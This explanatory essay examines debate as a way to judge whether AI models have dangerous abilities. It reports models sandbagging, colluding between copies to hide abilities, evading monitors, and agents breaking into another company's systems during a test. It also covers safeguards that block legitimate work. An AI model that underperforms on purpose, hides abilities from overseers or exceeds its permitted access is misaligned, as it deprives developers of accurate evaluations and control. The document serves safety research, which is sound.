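Alice's task is easier than Bob's only if the judge can check what she produces. A machine-checked proof is close to ideal. If Alice claims that the model can prove a certain theorem, she can submit a proof written for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only when every step follows. The judge doesn't have to understand the proof but must confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in dispute. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put one of their results into Lean, and the protocol in the formal version differs in a few details from the one in their paper. The judge also needs evidence that the tested model wrote the proof, because Alice is a capable AI system and could have written it herself.

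A laboratory plan for making a dangerous agent is much weaker evidence. If nobody can safely carry it out and no available assessor can grade it, it shows only that the model can write a plan.

Alice then has to argue that the plan would succeed by defending every step, while Bob needs to find only one that fails. If a plan has 30 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of working, the whole plan works only 21% of the time. Her "can" claim now includes a "for all" claim, because the plan has to survive every objection Bob could raise.

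Bob can defeat Alice's witness by finding a fatal flaw in this plan, but that does not show that the model cannot do the task, because it might write a better plan tomorrow. When a witness cannot be checked, a debate can easily end with neither claim established.

### Arguing from a missing prerequisite

Bob can sometimes defend "cannot" without checking each method. If every way of doing a task requires a certain skill, and no permitted method gives the model that skill, the model can't do the task. Balesni and colleagues give the deliberately trivial example that GPT-2, an early language model, cannot process audio, which is clear from its architecture and training data. Similarly, no prompt can make a model reliably state a random 128-bit key that it has never had access to, because each guess has a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of being right. These arguments don't depend on the method,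 so they also cover methods that nobody has thought of. They rely on the kind of known structure that Wu and colleagues call for.

Even the GPT-2 example depends on the budget. If the budget includes a speech-to-text program, GPT-2 can receive a transcript and continue it, so a task that seemed to require audio skills may not need them. The inference is sound only when the skill is necessary and nothing in the budget can supply or replace it.

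Google DeepMind used an argument of this form about whether its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, which is roughly knowledge of what it is and how people are using and monitoring it. It then cited tests as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If both are necessary, showing that either is missing would be enough.

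Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They looked for cases of severe harm that involved no stealth and found two clear ones. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. That loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, and a model causing such damage on purpose would still have to get its change accepted. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change can get through ordinary checks and cause severe harm, so it is doubtful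 that a saboteur would need exceptional stealth.

The claim that the skill is missing can be just as hard to defend, because it is also a claim of inability. Testing a prerequisite instead of the dangerous task helps if the prerequisite is safer to test, or so basic that the model fails by a wide margin, but every method must still be considered. The reviewers also judged that failed tests of situational awareness were only weak evidence of its absence, since a model can fail them for other reasons.

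Models can also learn a missing skill during the task. The textbook chapter *Limitations* describes how researchers gave Google's Gemini a grammar book and dictionary of Kalamang, a language with so few speakers that Gemini had probably never seen it in training. With both in its prompt, the model could translate Kalamang sentences. An evaluator who had tested its knowledge of Kalamang beforehand would have found none, and might have concluded that it couldn't translate the language. Barnett and Thiergart raise the same concern about dangerous tasks, where a model that narrowly fails at each component skill might learn what it lacks from material in the prompt.

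They also warn against relying on precursors, which are abilities that evaluators expect to see before a dangerous one. The dangerous ability may not require the precursor. If a third factor, such as a better training method, produces both, they may appear together, and the dangerous one could even come first. A missing precursor is therefore evidence for "cannot" only to the extent that someone can explain why the dangerous task depends on it.

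This kind of argument is easier to examine in a debate than the bare claim that every method fails. Alice can win by describing one way to do the task without the skill, or one permitted way to supply it, and the judge may be able to check either without running the dangerous task. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which lays out a version of the DeepMind argument step by step, records one such objection: a misaligned model without situational awareness could still cause harm. It also anticipates that future versions of the safety case would drop the inability argument. According to the outside reviewers, one reason the argument may not last is that developers are actively trying to build situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, because they make AI products more useful.

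## Which verdict should stand when neither side proves its case

In a debate about whether a model can make a known biological threat, Alice may present a plan that nobody can safely test, Bob may present several hundred failed attempts, and the judge may find neither convincing. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and releasing it with no extra safeguards amounts to ruling for Bob. A debate about an ability therefore needs a draw rule, which sets in advance which verdict stands if the judge remains unsure. Without one, an unsure judge who has to pick a winner will still favour one side, but the debaters won't know which.

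### Producing evidence and persuading the judge

Lawyers distinguish between two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence to make an issue worth deciding, and the burden of persuasion determines who loses if the judge is still unsure at the end. The two burdens can fall on different sides, as when a defendant pleads self-defence. In many countries, the defendant has to point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

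A debate about an ability could divide the burden of proof similarly. Alice would have to name a specific route, such as fine-tuning the model on published laboratory methods and connecting it to equipment. Bob would then have to persuade the judge that this route, and others like it, would fail. If Alice argued only that somebody might someday invent a better method, she would not have met her burden, and Bob would win.

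This gives Bob a finite task, but it also means that a route nobody has thought of is treated as nonexistent. Alice also needs evidence. The developer holds the weights, the test records and the version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, so it makes sense for the developer to produce the test results whichever side has to persuade the judge.

### What the two mistakes cost

The burden of persuasion should depend on what each mistake would cost. Let *r* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has the dangerous ability. Let C<sub>1</sub> be the cost of a false alarm, which means treating a harmless model as dangerous, and C<sub>2</sub> the cost of a miss, which means treating a dangerous model as harmless. Treating the model as dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − r)C<sub>1</sub>, and treating it as harmless has an expected cost of rC<sub>2</sub>. The developer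 should treat it as dangerous when

(1 − r)C<sub>1</sub> < rC<sub>2</sub>, which means r > C<sub>1</sub>/(C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub>)

If a miss (treating a dangerous model as harmless) costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should treat the model as dangerous when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose a false alarm costs $20 million in delays and lost business, and a miss costs $1 billion. At a 5% probability, treating the model as harmless has an expected cost of $50 million, against $19 million for treating it as dangerous. At 1%, the figures are $10 million and $19.8 million, so the developer should treat the model as harmless. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes cost the same, and about 0.1% if a miss costs a thousand times as much as a false alarm.

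*r* depends partly on how likely the ability seemed before the test, so a test at 95% confidence does not automatically bring *r* below 5%. For example, a test might return a harmless result 5% of the time for a capable model and every time for an incapable one. If the judge initially thought the model was 20% likely to have the ability, a harmless result lowers *r* to 1.2%, which is under the 2% threshold. If the judge started at 50%, the same result lowers *r* only to 4.8%, and the developer should still treat the model as dangerous.

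A drawn debate may barely change the estimated probability that the model has the dangerous ability. If draws are equally common whether or not a model has the ability, the judge should return to the probability they assigned before the debate.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer does in response. A filter that blocks a few harmless questions might do a thousandth as much harm as a miss, while shelving the model might do a fifth as much. The thresholds for acting would then be about 0.1% and 17%, so at a probability of 5% the developer should add the filter and release the model. Safeguards rarely work perfectly, and if they prevent only a fraction *s* of the harm from a miss, the threshold becomes C<sub>1</sub>/(C<sub>1</sub> + sC<sub>2</sub>), where C<sub>1</sub> is the harm from a false alarm and C<sub>2</sub> the harm from a miss. If a miss is 50 times as harmful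 as a false alarm and safeguards prevent half the harm, the threshold rises from 2% to 3.8%.

A developer bears most of the losses from delay, but the public would suffer most of the harm from a weapon. If the developer counts all of C<sub>1</sub> but only a tenth of C<sub>2</sub>, the ratio falls from 50 to 5 and the threshold rises from 2% to 17%. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to set the threshold.

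### Who should have to prove it

Some safety advocates want developers to bear the burden of persuasion, as drug companies do when they seek approval for a medicine. The alternative, presuming that a model is safe until evaluators find a danger, would reward developers for giving evaluators little time or access and would reward models for deliberately underperforming. In tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing.

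Safety cases already put the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise.

Critics of the comparison with medicines reply that drug regulators have often been too cautious and have kept safe, effective treatments from patients. Some would rather copy aviation regulation, which has a better reputation. But excessive caution about aircraft mostly costs money, whereas patients can die when a medicine is delayed. Delaying an AI model that would have helped doctors or network defenders may be more like delaying a medicine. Strict rules could also hold back a careful developer and let a careless one release a dangerous model first. These arguments raise the threshold by suggesting that C<sub>1</sub> is larger than it looks, but they don't show that the burden of proof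 belongs on the evaluators.

A more basic objection is that nobody can prove a negative about every possible method, so requiring developers to do so would amount to banning useful models. That is a good reason not to demand proof, but developers could instead have to show that the risk is acceptably low. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Under the 2% threshold, Bob likewise needs to show that the model is unlikely to have the ability. For a weak model, he can do this by showing that it lacks a necessary skill or fails much easier tasks.

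He may never get below 2% for the strongest models. The draw rule would then give the same verdict on every new model, and the developer would do better to spend its money on safeguards than on winning the argument.

A developer that appears to meet its burden of proof may still be wrong. Buhl and colleagues report criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. They found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

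### What developers do when they cannot rule an ability out

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, without having determined that the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" a danger threshold. The policy therefore treated an undecided case as if the model were dangerous. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic kept the option of removing the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

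OpenAI made a similar choice about GPT-5 later that year. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's doubts about Astra in August 2026 led to more burdensome precautions. Under its framework, a High rating delays release until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, while a Critical rating also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It took these steps 25 days before it concluded that Astra was over the threshold.

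OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the delays and extra computing that caution can require. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28. Monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%. Some of this would have happened without the doubts about Astra, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

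Precautions also burden users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own security flaws. Anthropic appears to have decided that some of its own precautions went too far. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

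Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, treats uncertainty differently at two thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, covers known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. Given this uncertainty, it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing. That precaution became the starting point for later models, and Anthropic applied the same protections to Mythos 5.1 because it is generally more capable than the earlier ones.

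Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, is for a model that could replace a leading specialist in novel weapons. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. None rated it at the level of a world-leading specialist, and reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and sometimes presented guesses as yields and doses. Anthropic ruled for Bob at this threshold, but it took some of the precautions that a ruling for Alice would have called for by keeping the extra restrictions on biology that it had applied to the previous model.

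Anthropic also tested how well a version of the model without its usual refusals could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. A draw rule would determine what should follow from such a result.

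The companies take the same approach in their newest releases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers to everyone with strong safeguards and to vetted organisations with looser ones. A false alarm therefore does less harm, since a legitimate biologist can apply for access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

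It is less clear what result would change a verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2, but asks what higher score would have counted as crossing it. Unless someone sets that score in advance, Bob can dismiss each better score Alice produces as still not high enough.

Current law leaves most of these choices to developers. Anthropic names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules that apply to it. The California act requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Under the EU code, signatories are to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This puts the burden on the developer, but the developer also writes the criteria. Neither the act nor the code sets a probability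 at which a company must treat a model as dangerous.

### How a draw rule changes the debaters' incentives

A debater who wins draws can win without persuading the judge of anything. Suppose Alice argues that the model has the ability and Bob argues, correctly, that it doesn't. In a clear debate, Bob would convince the judge 70% of the time, but Alice can raise so many vague possibilities that he does so only 20% of the time. If a draw counts as danger, this confusion raises her chance of winning from 30% to 80%. If a draw counts as safety, confusion doesn't help her unless it makes the judge believe that the model has the ability. Bob would then benefit from confusion instead, for example by submitting a safety case too long for anyone to check.

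Splitting the points after a draw does not remove the incentive to confuse the judge. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss 0, and a draw *w* to Alice and 1 − *w* to Bob. If Alice's chance of winning a clear debate is *a*, she prefers a draw when *w* is greater than *a*. Bob's chance is 1 − *a*, so he prefers a draw when *w* is less than *a*. Unless *w* equals *a*, exactly one debater wants to confuse the judge, and the choice of *w* only affects which one.

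If both debaters got nothing for a draw, a debater with a chance of winning would no longer have a reason to seek one. But a debater certain to lose would still have no reason to keep the debate clear. The game would also no longer be zero-sum, so the debaters could sometimes both gain by cooperating. The original case for debate relies on their being opponents.

The draw rule also affects how strong the honest-debater premise must be. If a draw counts as danger, an honest Alice only has to keep the judge in doubt, but an honest Bob, who already has the harder claim to defend, has to overcome every doubt a skilled opponent can raise. If Alice can always force a draw, every model gets the same verdict, so the debate gives the judge no information. The developer would then have to rely on its earlier estimate and on how harmful each of the two mistakes would be.

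Requiring Alice to name a specific route limits this tactic, since she can no longer earn a draw by raising general doubts. Bob's long safety case needs a different remedy, such as a protocol that rejects arguments that a single hidden error could overturn. The developer can also separate the debaters' reward from its own decision. For example, it could give Alice no reward for a draw during training but still add safeguards to the model whenever a debate ends in one. Bob would then gain from confusion instead of Alice, but a draw would no longer put an unsafeguarded model into use.

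## Who should debate: weaker models, or the strong model about itself

Requiring Alice to name a specific route helps only if she can find one, and that depends partly on which AI system plays her. A developer has three options. In an outside debate, two weaker models argue about the strong one. The developer would pick models it trusts not to deceive anyone, perhaps because they are too weak to deceive well. In a mixed debate, a weaker model argues against the strong model. In a self-debate, two copies of the strong model argue about their own abilities.

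| | Outside debate | Mixed debate | Self-debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the debaters know | Test records and known methods | The strong debater may know of abilities that its opponent has never seen | Both may know of hidden abilities |
| What they can run | Tests on the strong model, if the developer allows it | The strong debater can attempt the task itself | Either debater can attempt the task itself |
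| What they gain by winning | Reward, with no stake in the verdict | Reward, but the strong debater may prefer a verdict of "cannot" | Reward, but both may prefer a verdict of "cannot" |
| How it fails | Neither debater thinks of a method that works | The strong debater misleads its opponent or loses on purpose | Both keep quiet about an ability |

Outsiders can use other models' test results to predict a model's performance better than the model itself can. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared ways of predicting how a model would do on nine sets of tests. On the set that measured ordinary ability, the average results of other models had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's own results, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model's predictions about itself had a correlation of only 0.43, even after it had seen the exact questions.

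This correlation shows only that models tend to find the same subjects hard. A new model that scored 30 points higher on every subject would fit the pattern perfectly, even though the danger would come from its higher scores. Records of older models also can't reveal an ability that none of them had.

In an outside debate, both debaters are weaker than the model they are judging, so they may also be poor predictors. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which of their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen made better predictions about Llama's answers than Llama did, and the researchers concluded that a predictor's strength mattered more than whether it was judging itself.

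In a mixed debate, the strong model should probably argue for "can". If it argued for "cannot", a weaker Alice would have to find a working method against a better debater, who could fail her tests on purpose. A strong Alice can prove the ability by doing the task, and a weaker Bob may be able to check the result. But if the only evidence is a laboratory plan that nobody can test, she may write a plausible plan with a flaw Bob cannot find, causing a false alarm. A strong Alice who wants to hide the ability can also argue badly on purpose.

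Self-debate matches the debaters in strength. It also settles whether a witness came from the tested model or from Alice. Alice is a copy of the tested model, so the model can produce anything she produces, as long as her tools and training fit within the elicitation budget.

### The argument for self-debate

Suppose a model can break into well-defended servers but deliberately fails every test of this ability. The developer trains two copies of the model to debate whether it has the ability. Alice argues that it does, Bob argues that it doesn't, and Alice is rewarded whenever the judge sides with her. Her most convincing argument would be to break into a test server, which Bob could not convincingly rebut. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so Alice should learn to reveal what the model was hiding. If she still can't demonstrate the ability after long training, the judge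 has some evidence that the model lacks it.

This argument has four premises:

1. Alice knows that the model has the ability, or can find out by trying.
2. The reward outweighs any interest that both copies have in hiding it.
3. Alice reveals the ability at least occasionally during training, so that there is something to reward.
4. The judge can recognise a real demonstration.

The first three premises matter a great deal if Alice produces nothing, but not if she produces a witness that the judge can check, because such a witness is good evidence whatever led her to produce it. Suppose the judge initially thinks the model is 20% likely to have the ability, and Alice never wins when the model lacks it. For her failure to lower that probability to 2%, she would have to succeed 92% of the time when the model has the ability. If her success depended only on the first three premises, and these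 held independently, each would have to hold about 97% of the time.

### Whether a model knows its own abilities

Models usually overestimate their own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried. Every model was overconfident, although most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. In another experiment, models could accept or decline paid jobs, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. Some declined more jobs after experiencing failures, but all remained overconfident.

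*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that is closer to self-debate. One agent tried to complete a software task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the first had succeeded. On 100 tasks, agents using Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but the true rate was 22%. With Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 61% and 27%. Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a faulty fix an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting reviewer found the fault and gave it 25%. These results give some support for having a Bob whose job is to find problems.

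Newer models still have this weakness. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) tested models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks, and the worst, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, by 38.

Underconfidence does more harm than overconfidence in Alice's case. If she wrongly thinks the model can't do something, she may never try, and the ability will stay hidden, whereas an overconfident attempt only fails and loses her the debate. Kaddour and colleagues found that when the agents had succeeded at a task, only 11% of their estimates put the chance of success below 30%. However, no model is likely to be able to distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 1 in 10,000, so Alice would have to make thousands of attempts to find abilities that rare.

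It is less clear whether a copy knows anything about the model that an outsider couldn't work out. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) found that models were generally poor at predicting features of their own answers, such as whether a question would be hard for them, and that larger models were not consistently better. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict either their own behaviour or that of "capable AI agents in general", and the general question worked about as well.

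In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from the internal activity of mostly small models whether a model would answer a question correctly. On factual questions where two models' results differed, using the answering model's own activity gave a classifier an advantage of about 5%, and none in mathematics. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour better than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. These results may be compatible, since explaining an answer already given is a different task from predicting one in advance.

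The models in these experiments had no particular reason to hide an ability. Barkan and colleagues point out that poor self-knowledge also makes sandbagging harder. Suppose a model wants to score 50% and believes it would get 90% of the questions right if it tried. It will try on about 56% and fail the rest on purpose. If its real success rate is 60%, it will score only about 33%, and the testers may notice that this is implausibly low. A model doesn't need to make this calculation if it fails every question on a topic.

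A judge should be wary of asking a model about itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that models reported harmful behaviour at rates about 15 percentage points lower when the question named them than when it was about AI agents in general. Their study was about behaviour rather than ability, but a model might be just as reluctant to admit that it can do something dangerous.

### Whether both copies would rather hide it

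*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) found that having an opponent during training can make an AI judge harder to fool. An opponent helps less if both debaters want to fool the judge in the same way. A model that understands its situation might expect new safeguards or retraining if the judge decides it has a dangerous ability. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can train models to resist attempts to draw out their abilities.

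The reward is only a number that the training process uses to decide which behaviour to strengthen. If the developer holds a debate without training, Alice has no reward to weigh against concealment, only an instruction to argue for "can". A model that ignored an instruction to do its best on a test may ignore this one too.

Now suppose the copies do pursue reward. A win is worth 1, a loss −1, and keeping the ability secret is worth *h* to each copy. If Alice cares only about her own reward, she will reveal the ability whenever *h* is below 2, because turning a loss into a win gains her 2. If she cares about the total for both copies, Bob's loss cancels her win, so she would keep quiet for any *h* above zero. The zero-sum rule therefore gives debaters a reason to expose each other only when their interests are separate.

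The developer could add a bonus *b* for any demonstration that passes a check. A copy that cared about the total would then reveal the ability if *b* exceeded 2*h*, but nobody knows how large *h* would be. The bonus would also mean the debate was no longer zero-sum. That might be acceptable, since Lechner and colleagues show that making debaters compete can be a worse way to learn than letting them cooperate. However, their result doesn't cover debaters who cooperate to hide something.

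Copies might not need to communicate to coordinate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) mention in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that separate runs of an AI system may be able to coordinate simply because the same system underlies them. Each copy could expect the other to make the same decision about whether to keep a secret.

Alice can also win by revealing one danger while hiding a worse one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments to serve another aim. In a debate about cyberattacks, Alice might reveal a slow, expensive attack and say nothing about a cheap one. The verdict would be correct, but the developer might build its safeguards against the wrong attack.

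There is some encouraging evidence about collusion. In *Exploration Hacking in AI Debate* (2026), Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B to debate multiple-choice questions, with instructions to answer health questions badly and all others normally. The copies agreed less on health questions than on other questions, although the researchers had suspected they would agree on wrong answers to the health questions. Judges also tended to penalise debaters who tried to underperform. This was a fairly small model following a simple instruction, so a stronger model with its own reasons to underperform might collude more successfully.

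### Whether training would find the revealing argument

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. The experiment by Brown and colleagues used 256 training steps of 128 debates each, or 32,768 debates. If Alice revealed a hidden ability in one debate in a million, she would have about a 3% chance of revealing it at least once in that many debates. A model might also deliberately avoid certain behaviour so that training cannot reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking.

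A developer might not notice that a debater had never tried its best argument, because training usually stops when the reward levels off, and the reward would level off in either case. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore argues in its alignment team's 2025 research agenda that developers need some further reason to believe that the debaters have found their best strategies.

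Brown and colleagues also showed that a model can be slow to use knowledge it already has. They trained a small model to accept a liar's false answers to health questions, using only questions the model could answer correctly on its own. At first it caught 8% of the lies. They then rewarded it for catching them. With a perfect judge, it caught about 74% by the end of training and was still improving, while a version without the initial training had levelled off near 90% much earlier. The gap was wider with weaker judges.

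In the experiment with two copies, performance recovered much more slowly on health questions than on other questions, and longer debates made that recovery even slower. Health questions made up only about 14% of the training, and what the copies learned from other topics barely carried over to health. When the researchers removed the instruction to underperform, this learning carried over almost perfectly. When they kept the instruction but used equal numbers of health and other questions, performance on both recovered at the same rate.

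Training debaters on harmless topics may not prepare them for dangerous ones. If a model hides only its skill with biological weapons, for example, practice debates about chess or programming may do little to reveal it. Holding more of the practice debates on biology would help, but the developer would first have to suspect that the model was hiding its skill in that area.

Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (2025) suggests training debaters to point out flaws that people have planted or already know about. A developer could adapt this by planting harmless abilities in a model, training it to hide them, and counting how many a self-debate reveals. If Alice exposed all of 36 planted abilities, the developer could be 95% confident that she exposes such abilities at least 92% of the time. She might do worse on an ability that the model had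 learned to hide on its own.

### What a safety case based on debate would need

Buhl and colleagues work out what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate training. They imagine an AI agent that does research for an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The danger is that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The company trains it by debate to answer honestly, and the safety case makes four claims:

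1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the agent is in use, because the debate training continues.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The first claim requires what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not giving up high rewards by leaving some strategies untried. They write that they do not currently know how to get these, and expect to need new ways of examining a model's internal workings. They list six ideas:

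- train a separate model to predict how much more reward further exploration would bring
- take the best of many attempts by a trusted model, as a minimum that the debater should be able to reach
- use formal explanations of the network to predict whether training stopped because of poor exploration
- look for extra training data that would have an unusually large effect on the reward
- study models that researchers have deliberately trained to avoid exploring
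- train one debater further while the other stays fixed, and see whether the fixed debater starts to lose

Some choices of debater would be less useful for finding dangerous abilities. A trusted model's best attempts cannot show that the strong model is hiding an ability that only it has. If the strong model debates a copy of itself, training one copy further could expose strategies that the other had overlooked, but this could also fail to reveal a hidden ability if both copies avoid the same argument.

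Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques", although they are hopeful about improving it. They also limit the argument to honesty in AI research, where they expect people's judgments to be less biased than on many other subjects.

The argument would be even harder to make about a model's dangerous abilities. An agent that answers 1,000 research questions with a 1% error rate makes about ten mistakes, and the company can arrange its work so that they do little damage. But a single wrong verdict about biological weapons could lead a company to release a dangerous model, and further training cannot undo the release if the company has published the weights. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their third and fourth claims fail when a few errors could cause great harm.

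The reasoning may also be circular. Their safety case works only if the model does not deliberately underperform during training, but a debate about abilities is partly meant to find out whether the model is underperforming. Another step relies on an AI system that imitates human judges. They suggest showing that this system is not secretly misjudging debates by testing whether it can deceive, which is itself an inability argument.

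For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that judges who considered every argument and counterargument would mostly reach correct answers to research questions. But the answer to a question about a model's abilities may depend on an experiment nobody has run.

Finally, rewarding Alice for convincing demonstrations of cyberattacks would probably make her better at them. The developer would have to guard or delete the trained copy. Her training would also have to count towards the elicitation budget, since she might gain an ability that the original model lacked.

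### Letting the judge order tests

A judge who can order a test during the debate can use the result as well as the debaters' arguments. If Alice says the model can get past a certain login system and Bob denies it, the judge can have the model try. The debaters' main job is then to choose experiments. Alice looks for a test the model will pass, and Bob looks for the weakest step in her case and asks the judge to test it.

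Holland and colleagues describe a version of doubly-efficient debate for processes that involve chance. Alice states the probability of each step, and if Bob disputes one, the judge samples that step repeatedly and rules against Alice if her figure is too far from the observed rate. The mathematical guarantee requires millions of samples even in fairly easy cases, so nobody would follow the protocol literally with expensive tests.

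A test takes fewer attempts when the debaters' predictions are far apart. Suppose Alice predicts that the model will complete a step 60% of the time and Bob predicts 5%. The judge can order ten attempts and rule for Alice if at least three succeed. If one of the predictions is right, the judge will rule wrongly only about 1% of the time. If Alice had predicted 6%, the judge would need more than 5,000 attempts to keep the chance of error at 5%. The judge should therefore ask both debaters to write down their predictions first, and should then test a step on which they strongly disagree.

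It also matters who performs the test. In an outside debate, the strong model has to perform it and may fail deliberately. In a self-debate, Alice can perform it herself, and she at least earns a reward for succeeding. Success is evidence of the ability in either case, but failure is better evidence that the ability is missing if Alice was the one trying, though only to the extent that the premises about her knowledge, motives and training hold.

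The judge would also need to limit the number of tests, or Bob could delay a losing debate by asking for more. If the debaters shared this limit, each test Bob requested would leave Alice one fewer chance to demonstrate the ability. The judge could solve this by giving each debater a separate limit, but Alice could still test only the routes she has thought of.

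## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A judge who can order tests still depends on the debaters to choose what to test. The debaters may not know what to choose if they face an obfuscated argument. Both are sure that such an argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it with feasible effort. Obfuscated arguments threaten the honest-debater premise because the honest debater knows the truth and can still lose.

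### How researchers ran into the problem

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people standing in for AI systems. Two people who understood a physics puzzle argued for different answers before a judge who didn't. One puzzle was to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

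*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues kept changing the rules to stop dishonest debaters from winning. At first these debaters dodged questions, so the team made both sides break their arguments into short claims and had the judge rule on a single disputed one. Dishonest debaters then relied on words with more than one meaning. The team responded by letting each debater question a copy of the opponent that had not seen the later rounds.

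They had no answer to arguments whose flaw nobody could find. Under their rules, the judge accepted an argument if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it. In one debate, about how far water would squirt from two pipes, Beth Barnes played both sides. She believed the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side could use the Bernoulli principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one jet would go further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

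The judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing. The team didn't want to rely on that, because the judge would then have to weigh two large arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* and said they had no fix. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

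They also gave a recipe in formal logic. To defend a claim G, a debater picks some statement B that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

1. B implies G.
2. If B implies G, then G is true.

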